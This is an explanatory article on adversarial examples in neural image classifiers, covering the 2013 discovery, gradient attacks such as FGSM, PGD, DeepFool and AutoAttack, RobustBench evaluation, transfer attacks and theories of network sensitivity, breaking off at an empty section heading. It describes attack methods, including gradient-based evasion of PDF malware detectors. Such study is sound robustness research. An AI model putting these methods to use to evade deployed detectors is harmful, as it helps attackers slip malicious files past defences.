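# Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks and Smoothness as a Defence Against Gradient Search

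## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In the usual case, an image classifier (a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) labels a photograph correctly until someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence. The pattern looks like static, but it is calculated from the network itself.

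Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known ones to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had built them against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, researchers found that the same trick worked easily on the deep networks that had just become the best image classifiers available.

### The 2013 experiment

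Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They took a trained classifier f, an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l picked in advance. Then they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

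The symbol ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, and the condition on the pixels keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by using a standard optimiser to minimise the length plus a penalty for not producing the intended wrong answer. For every network and sample they tried, they found a very close image that the network misclassified. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label a random selection of pictures it had classified correctly as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

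Their best-known numbers come from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. They measured distortion as the standard deviation of the change per pixel. Computed changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

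That comparison is a little loose, since the paper does not name the network that scored 51%. In a tighter comparison from the same paper, three small networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of clean test digits. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.06 raised this only to between 2.2 and 2.6%, but a change of about the same size, computed for the particular network, raised it to 100%. The increase in errors here therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the change, not its size. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" around an image, which random sampling is very unlikely to hit but optimisation finds quickly.

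Some adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not built for. Digits built to fool one of the three networks fooled a second, with different layer sizes, 26% of the time, and a third, trained on a separate half of the data, 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, those figures rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused error rates below 3%.

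### The assumption that failed

People who build classifiers had largely assumed that a network gives a point very near a training example the same answer as the example. Formally, for a training example x, there is some small radius ε such that the network gives a high probability to the correct class for every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. The debate at the time was about distant inputs, such as an image of the same object from another viewpoint, which may differ in nearly every pixel.

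A tiny change to an image of a 3 does not make it a 7. Many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that label a new input by its similarity to known examples, depend on the assumption that such a change will not alter the classifier's label either. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for deep networks. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the failure because test sets contain naturally occurring images, which are almost never adversarial.

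### Loss, gradients and distance

Making the failure precise takes a handful of definitions. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and the *loss* is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The common choice is cross-entropy:

loss(x, y; w) = −log p(y | x; w)

Here y is the correct label and w stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01.

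The loss depends on the input and on the weights, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The *weight gradient*, ∇w loss, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights against it to reduce the loss. The *input gradient*, ∇x loss, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed, and an attacker moves the pixels along it to increase the loss. For a linear score g(x) = w · x + b, the gradient with respect to the weights is x, and the gradient with respect to the input is w.

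To call a change "slight", one needs a measure of distance, or *norm*. Two are standard:

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₘ²)

‖r‖∞ = the largest of |r₁|, |r₂|, …, |rₘ|

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels. The L-infinity norm looks only at the pixel that changed most, so a limit on it lets every pixel move at once, each by a little. The *perturbation ball* is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε of x:

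B(x, ε) = { x + r : ‖r‖ ≤ ε }

*Local smoothness* means that the network's output changes little inside a small ball of this kind. The *Lipschitz constant* is a stricter and more global measure. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x + r)‖ ≤ L ‖r‖ for all x and r

where f now stands for the network's numerical outputs instead of its final label. As Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, one can bound L for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers. The bound works in one direction only. A small value guarantees that no adversarial example exists nearby, while a large value does not show that one does.

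*Curvature* describes how fast the gradient itself changes. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, then for a small change r

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + ∇x loss · r + ½ rᵀHr

The middle term on the right is the slope and the last is the curvature. Halving r halves the slope term but quarters the curvature term, so for small enough changes the slope term is larger unless it is zero. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, compared the two terms in five trained image classifiers by changing the internal features that feed the last layer in the direction that raises the loss fastest. At a change of one thousandth of the features' length, the slope term was typically about ten times a standard estimate of the curvature term. At one hundredth, the two were about equal. A defence that controls only one of the terms therefore leaves much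 of the possible increase in loss uncontrolled.

*Robust accuracy*, finally, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the ball:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of test pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε)

This is hard to compute because it depends on every input in the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of those inputs. A certificate is a proof that no input in the ball changes the network's answer, so counting the correctly classified inputs that have one gives a lower bound.

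### Smoothness is about inputs, flatness is about weights

The word "flat" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because the loss can be flat in either of two spaces. Smoothness in the input concerns what happens when someone alters the picture and leaves the network alone. *Flatness* concerns what happens when someone disturbs the weights and leaves the picture alone. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) gives a strict definition: weights w at a minimum of the loss are Δ-flat if

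loss(x, y; w + δ) = loss(x, y; w) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ Δ

and the loss rises for some larger δ. Trained networks seldom have an exactly level floor, so most work uses a looser version and asks how much the loss changes. That is the sense in Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, who disturb the weights and record whether the loss changes significantly.

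A network's flatness with respect to its weights can change greatly while its sensitivity to its input stays the same. Consider a toy network with output w₂ × max(0, w₁x) and both weights equal to 1, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Changing w₁ to 100 and w₂ to 0.01 leaves the output the same for every input, so the input gradient and any adversarial examples also stay the same. However, adding 0.01 to w₂ raises the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.01 in the original network and from 1 to 2 in the rescaled one.

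Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that any deep network built from such units can be converted into an equivalent network at an arbitrarily sharper minimum. Opazo found a similar defect in a flatness score still in use. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's last layer does not change its predictions, but it can increase the score without limit. Even switching between two textbook ways of writing the same classifier doubles the score on average.

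Flatness is still relevant to attacks. Weights multiply inputs, so a change to the weights can sometimes have the same effect as a change to the input. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that a suitably defined flatness implies robustness close to an input, but not further away. Opazo disputes the certificate they derive from it. The link needs an argument because a flatness score alone does not establish how a network behaves when the picture changes.

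### The standard test

Most measurements of robustness use two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce and colleagues, uses an L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change every value by up to 8 in CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range, and by up to 4 in ImageNet. RobustBench also has an L2 track for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5.

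These budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. They also grant that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient, because a real attacker could instead rotate the picture or shift its colours. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still used both budgets in July 2026, when it compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models and 30 defended ImageNet models from the leaderboard, none newer than 2024.

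RobustBench scores a model by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, each tried on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The last row of its CIFAR-10 table lists an ordinary network with no defence, which classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255.

A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture would have higher robust accuracy than the ordinary network, which scores zero. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equal in size, so this classifier would score 10% on clean images and 10% under any attack, since no change to the input can alter its answer. It is also perfectly smooth, but smoothness has no value unless the answer is right to begin with. It is difficult to make a classifier both smooth and accurate. In April 2026 the leaderboard's top model had reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

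### The same search without a wrong label

Nothing in the method requires a picture, or even a wrong label. In the same year as Szegedy's group, and independently of it, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted 2017), used gradients to attack classifiers that detect malicious software in PDF files. Such a detector computes a continuous score g(x), high for malicious files and low for legitimate ones, and raises an alarm above a threshold. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker lower the score as far as possible within a distance limit:

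minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where x₀ is the original malicious file. They could have stopped as soon as the file slipped under the threshold, but a defender can answer that by moving the threshold a little. Pushing the score well past it is safer for the attacker. Removing parts of a PDF tends to break the file, so they allowed only additions, and five to ten added keywords were enough to get nearly every file past a linear detector.

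They also saw that following the gradient can lead the search into regions with no training data, where very little constrains the score. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, they altered a 3 until a linear classifier reliably labelled it a 7, but the result only weakly resembled a 7.

Reversing the sign makes the same procedure raise a score instead of lowering it. For example, a network might predict how strong a proposed material will be, or how well a plan will turn out. Following the gradient of that prediction with respect to the design or plan produces an input with a high predicted score, but the search may move far from any real example. A *gradient-found input* is any input obtained by following the gradient of a network's output or loss, whether or not it stays close to a real example. Adversarial examples found this way are the special case in which the change is small and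 the right answer is already known. A person can look at an altered photograph and see that the network is wrong, but nobody knows the right answer for a new design in advance, so a high prediction may reflect either a good design or an error in the network that the search has found.

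## How gradient search finds these inputs

An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate the input gradient with one backward pass, the same computation that gives the weight gradient during training. Gradient attacks differ mainly in how many times they repeat this calculation and how they keep the altered image inside the perturbation ball.

### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the cheapest of these attacks by ignoring curvature altogether. Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small change r,

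loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₘrₘ

In an L-infinity ball, each rᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of what happens to the other pixels. The sum is therefore largest when each term is as large as it can be on its own, which means setting rᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative:

r = ε sign(g)

gain in loss ≈ ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₘ|) = ε‖g‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the full budget, even where the gradient is tiny. In an L2 ball the pixels share one budget, so the best step is r = ε g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

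For a linear classifier, the expansion is exact, so FGSM finds the worst change in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is much larger than 8/255, but people can still read the altered digits easily because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. FGSM is only approximate on deep networks, but it still made one misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. It also made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel a photograph with a change about as large as the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store.

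### Why random noise does so little

A worked example shows how much of this comes from choosing the signs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every entry of the gradient has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314. The sign step gains

0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

Now move every input by the same amount but choose each sign by tossing a coin. Each input adds or subtracts about 0.000314, and the expected total is zero. The typical size of the total, its standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

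0.0314 × √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017

The sign step has √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of a typical random step. If the network started with a probability of 0.99 on the correct label, the sign step would cut it to about 0.38, while a random step with a harmful effect of typical size would cut it to about 0.97. Trying more random patterns does not help much, because the chance that any given one achieves even half the gain of the sign step is below one in 10¹⁶⁶. Stronger noise does not help either, because it would have to be 55 times as large, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

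Equal gradient entries are the extreme case. In general the ratio is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which is smaller when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

### Many steps

FGSM relies on a gradient calculated at the original image, and that gradient becomes a worse guide as the image moves away from it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, even found successful changes that pointed partly against the original gradient. They made projected gradient descent (PGD), which recalculates the gradient after every small step, the standard attack. For an L-infinity ball it works as follows:

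1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around x.
2. Calculate the input gradient there, and move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back. A pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of the allowed range, and a pixel below 0 or above 1 returns to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs changes the label.

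In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇x loss(xₜ)) )

Mądry and colleagues measured how much extra steps strengthen attacks on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist them. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

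Projection lets the search continue after it reaches the edge of the ball. With seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel that always moved the same way would travel 14, well past the limit. If the image were clipped only after the last step, the search could not adjust the other pixels to make up for what the clipping removed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured this loss by adding a cap on the change to any one colour value to attacks that already limited the summed change over all pixels. Projecting during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping afterwards. With projection during the search, caps of 32/255 or less still left a median of 97% of the original success on ordinary networks.

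Random starts and restarts matter because the loss has many local maxima inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at distinct points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Restarts still found more errors, since the attack needs only one successful run per image. On a robust MNIST network, PGD with 40 steps and one start reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Using 20 starts reduced it to 90.4%, and also increasing the steps to 100 reduced it to 89.3%.

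Because the losses were similar, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L-infinity robustness. However, the conjecture is about loss, and an input with a higher loss is not necessarily misclassified.

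*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. The first has a cross-entropy loss of 1.196. The network gives the correct label a probability of 30% and the next label 20%, so its answer is still right. The second has a lower loss, 1.057, because the correct label has a probability of 35%, but the attack succeeds because a wrong label has 57%. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, and the network answers with whichever label has the highest probability.

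Their remedy is an attack that first lowers the probability of the correct label, then lowers the probabilities of the weaker wrong labels one after another so that probability concentrates on the strongest wrong label. Liu and colleagues report that this outperforms earlier gradient attacks, some of which already targeted the gap between labels, including one that is part of the standard test described below.

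### Searching for the nearest mistake

PGD searches for the highest loss within a ball of fixed size around the original input. Minimum-distance attacks, such as the one Szegedy's group used in 2013, search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that Goodfellow's group designed FGSM to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example.

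Let m(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so that the network is right while m(x) is positive. If m were linear, the distance to the nearest mistake would be

m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₂ in the L2 norm, or m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₁ in the L-infinity norm

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, takes the step given by this approximation, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes. In the formula, halving the gradient at the same score gap doubles the distance, which is why one might want a smoother network. DeepFool gives a distance for each image, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget.

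### AutoAttack

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to remove these choices. Its four attacks use the same settings for every network.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, to explore widely, then takes smaller steps to refine the best point it has found. It checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

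One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR). Logits are the raw scores z that a network converts into probabilities, and

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The DLR loss is positive only when the network is wrong. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither the network's answers nor the DLR loss, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Across 43 networks, average accuracy under the best fixed-step PGD attack was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, aiming in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

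The third component, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack, also aimed at nine labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and uses the network's scores to decide which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries. It is normally the weakest of the four because it has less information. Croce and Hein included it because the other three can all fail on a network whose gradients are uninformative, while random search may still succeed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks to check its own defence, because the gradients would be suspect if Square Attack did better.

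In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran each component separately on a robust CIFAR-10 network. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
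| FAB, targeted | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| AutoAttack, all four | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |

On this network, adding the rest of AutoAttack to targeted DLR lowers accuracy under attack by only 0.05 points. On other networks, a single attack can miss far more. Croce and Hein found one network that kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and 0.00% against targeted DLR. Another kept 58.13% against FAB but only 0.26% against the full set. Square Attack was the strongest component on MNIST. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack overall, though it still trailed the best attack by as much as 12 points, which is a large error.

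When Croce and Hein applied the full AutoAttack set to 49 published defences with deterministic outputs, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the defence's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. The robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so PGD had overestimated it only slightly.

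### How RobustBench applies it

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each model themselves instead of relying on the figures that developers submit.

Croce and colleagues limit their leaderboard to networks that generally have non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder to run, without making the network more robust, and no standard test works well on all of them. The leaderboard therefore leaves out some defences that might be sound.

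AutoAttack also warns the user when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The rule came from tests on a network whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack found 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered the accuracy to 7.40%.

No fixed test can account for every defence, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks that researchers have adapted to one network, and lists the lowest figure as "best known" accuracy. In the April 2026 copy of the table, the model MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure there. An adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts the model second. Its entry carries no warning, so AutoAttack's figure can be inaccurate even when the table doesn't flag it.

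### The cost of testing

Pan and colleagues put the time for a full AutoAttack run on the two leading CIFAR-10 models at 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single Nvidia V100 processor. Researchers with less computing power run reduced versions. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests only a quarter of the images, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point. The paper's models can still be compared with one another because they are all tested on the same images with the same attacks, but small differences from leaderboard figures mean little.

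Pan and colleagues propose an alternative, the Constraint Relaxation Attack, which lets the search leave the ball temporarily. This can take it past a local maximum where ordinary PGD would get stuck. The attack works in cycles of 30 steps. For the first ten steps of each cycle, it enlarges the ball by the current step size, then it restores the original limit. It halves the step size for each new cycle. After every step, it trims a copy of the image to the original ball and checks whether that copy fools the network.

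Across 105 RobustBench models, the new attack needed on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, and it found a lower robust accuracy on 95 of them. The reductions in accuracy are small. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, and without relaxation the new attack gave 73.71%, the same as AutoAttack. Relaxation thus explains the additional successes, while much of the reduction in passes probably comes from other choices, such as omitting thousands of random queries. Those queries are also the safeguard against uninformative gradients, so the new attack is a riskier choice for an unfamiliar defence. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of quick training methods, keeps AutoAttack as its main standard and uses the new attack as a supplement.

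### Attacking a network through another one

All the gradient attacks described so far require the target's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute network on similar data, run PGD on the substitute and submit the resulting image to the target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that inputs built for one network also fool another.

An attack can transfer even when the two gradients match only loosely. In the worked example above, suppose the signs of the substitute's gradient agree with the target's on 60% of the inputs. The 40% with the wrong sign cancel part of the gain from the other 60%, so the attack keeps a fifth of its full gain, about 0.19. That is still eleven times the typical effect of random signs.

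Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer among six MNIST classifiers, including three linear ones and two ordinary networks with hidden layers. Error rates on classifiers other than the one under attack ran from 2% to 87.1%, but the higher rates can overstate transfer. The most heavily constrained linear classifier already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits, so its 21.1% error on digits altered to fool one of the networks is no evidence of transfer. The two ordinary networks are easier to compare because both classified every unaltered digit in this experiment correctly. Changes built for the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate on the smaller one, and changes built for the smaller network caused 6.6% on the larger, while random noise of greater size caused no errors.

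Adversarial changes also transfer between networks that share no training data. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested changes made for one network on a network trained on the other half. Across all such pairs, the transferred changes caused error rates of 5.1 to 8.2%, which rose to 22 to 50% when the changes were enlarged. A change whose direction is only partly right for the target can therefore cause many errors if the attacker is allowed to enlarge it.

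A transferred attack is usually weaker than a direct one. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD computed on an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients. When the copy had ordinary training instead, accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as on clean images. They also found that transfer weakened as the two networks' gradients became less correlated, which fits the idea that a transferred attack depends on how many of the gradients' signs match.

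Studies disagree on whether an ordinary or a robust network makes the better substitute. Croce and colleagues report that attacks transfer well from ordinary networks to robust ones and poorly the other way. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found the reverse on MNIST, where examples built on a robust network caused a 40.9% error rate on an ordinary one, compared with 19.6% in the other direction. In either case, keeping the weights secret does not prevent gradient attacks, because the attacker can take the gradients from a different network.

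## Why ordinary networks are so sensitive

An ordinary network is vulnerable to gradient attacks because a small change to its input, in a well-chosen direction, changes its output a lot. Researchers disagree about why training produces such networks. Some explanations focus on the arithmetic of adding up thousands of inputs, and others on the patterns that networks learn. These explanations imply different benefits and drawbacks of smoothing a network.

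### How steep a network could be

Szegedy and colleagues began with the weights alone. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The multiplication stretches a change in the input by at most the largest singular value of W. Adding a constant leaves the change as it was, and replacing negative values with zero never lengthens it. The largest singular value is therefore an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the bounds for the five convolutional and three fully connected layers of AlexNet gives

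2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

This product covers only AlexNet's eight layers with weights, because the layers that normalise contrast need separate bounds. The product would allow an input change of length 0.001 to move the output by nearly 800.

The product is only an upper bound, so there may be no input at which the network is that sensitive. Suppose one linear layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A network reaches the product only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and ReLU removes none of it along the way.

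Adversarial examples can also arise with far less steepness than this. The distortions that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches averaged 0.0065, which amounts to a total length of about 2.5 for an image with 150,000 colour values. If the correct label scored 10 points higher than "ostrich", that gap would have to close at an average rate of only 4 points per unit of length. The bound is consistent with AlexNet's weakness but cannot explain it, because an explanation has to account for the slopes that networks actually have around real images.

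### Linear and steep at once

Szegedy's group described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed too much linearity instead. In their view, a network sums many small contributions much as a linear classifier does, so thousands of tiny input changes with the right signs add up to a large change in the output.

The two descriptions are compatible because a large slope and high curvature are separate problems. The function 100x has no curvature, but moving x by 0.03 changes the output by 3. The function 0.01 sin(100x) has a curvature of up to 100, but its slope never exceeds 1 and its output stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Inside a small ball, a network can resemble the first function, nearly linear but steep enough to be vulnerable. "Smooth" can mean that the slope is small or that it changes slowly, and an ordinary network may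 be smooth only in the second sense.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that this combination is normal in networks with random weights. Their network has k hidden units and takes d input numbers:

f(x) = (1/√k) × (a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ · x))

Each weight vector wᵢ is random with a length of about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The answer is the sign of f(x). The input has length √d, so that each of its numbers has a typical size of 1. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, a network with a smooth activation then has

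- an output |f(x)| of about 1
- a slope ‖∇f(x)‖₂ of about 1
- a curvature of at most about 1/√d in any direction

The slope stays the same as d grows because the gradient is a sum of k random unit vectors with random signs, divided by √k. The curvature shrinks because a random weight vector in a high-dimensional space has only a small component along any given direction.

For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. A gradient step of length 2, less than 4% of the input's length, changes the output by about 2, which is enough to flip a typical answer. The curvature term contributes at most about 0.04.

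The theorem for smooth activations holds for any width above a modest minimum and well below exponential in d. For ReLU, the width must also exceed d by a logarithmic factor, so widths close to d remain an open case. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader class of activations. As the network and its input grow, the relative size of the step needed to change the sign shrinks to zero. In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, a gradient step flipped the sign for every input they tried once d and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though the deeper ones had to be larger before the sign flipped for every input.

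A random network has not learned anything, so these results describe only networks at the start of training. They also don't explain why attacks with many steps work better than a single step, an objection that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) raises against the linear account. Part of the explanation is that the two faults matter at different stages. On an ordinary network, the slope is usually enough for one step to succeed. Training against single-step attacks can produce networks that resist one step but still fail against many, and the changing gradient matters much more in those networks.

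### Larger images, steeper networks

Goodfellow's linear argument implies that vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to the square root of d. Designers usually set a network's initial weights so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A unit with d inputs then has weights of typical size 1/√d. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, the total effect is

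d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

The weights would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d for the effect to stay constant. Starting with smaller weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would shrink toward zero as it passed through a deep network.

Their theorem extends this from one unit to nearly any feedforward ReLU network at the start of training. It assumes that ReLU switches off half of the units independently of the weights, and that the weights average zero, are uncorrelated and have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. It also assumes that all pixels have equivalent connections to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks. Under these conditions, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as √d, whatever the network's depth or layout. Since √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same change per pixel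 should raise the loss about seven times as much on the larger image. The L2 norm of the gradient does not grow, but if an L2 attacker may change each pixel by the same typical amount, the total change allowed grows as √d, and so does the effect on the loss. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

The assumptions about the weights no longer hold after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks as well. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. With little or no regularisation, the gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d and the networks became more vulnerable, while their accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

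Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no information, so it is a useful test of whether the vulnerability comes from the images or the networks. A network that averaged each block of copies would be no more vulnerable than one trained on the small originals, because each original pixel's gradient would be divided among its copies. Ordinary training does not produce such a network. Training on PGD attacks came close, and with enough of it, vulnerability no longer depended on image size.

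In tests on real pictures, networks also become easier to fool as the number of inputs grows, but the rate varies widely. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution pictures to several sizes and trained separate classifiers on each. They measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies d by 39, so under the √d rule the squared change needed should fall by the same factor. For undefended networks on food photographs and AI-generated pictures, it fell by factors of about 6.5 to 130. The networks differed in design and had already been trained on other images, so it is not surprising that a rule for random weights is only a rough guide.

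### Why training does not flatten the slope

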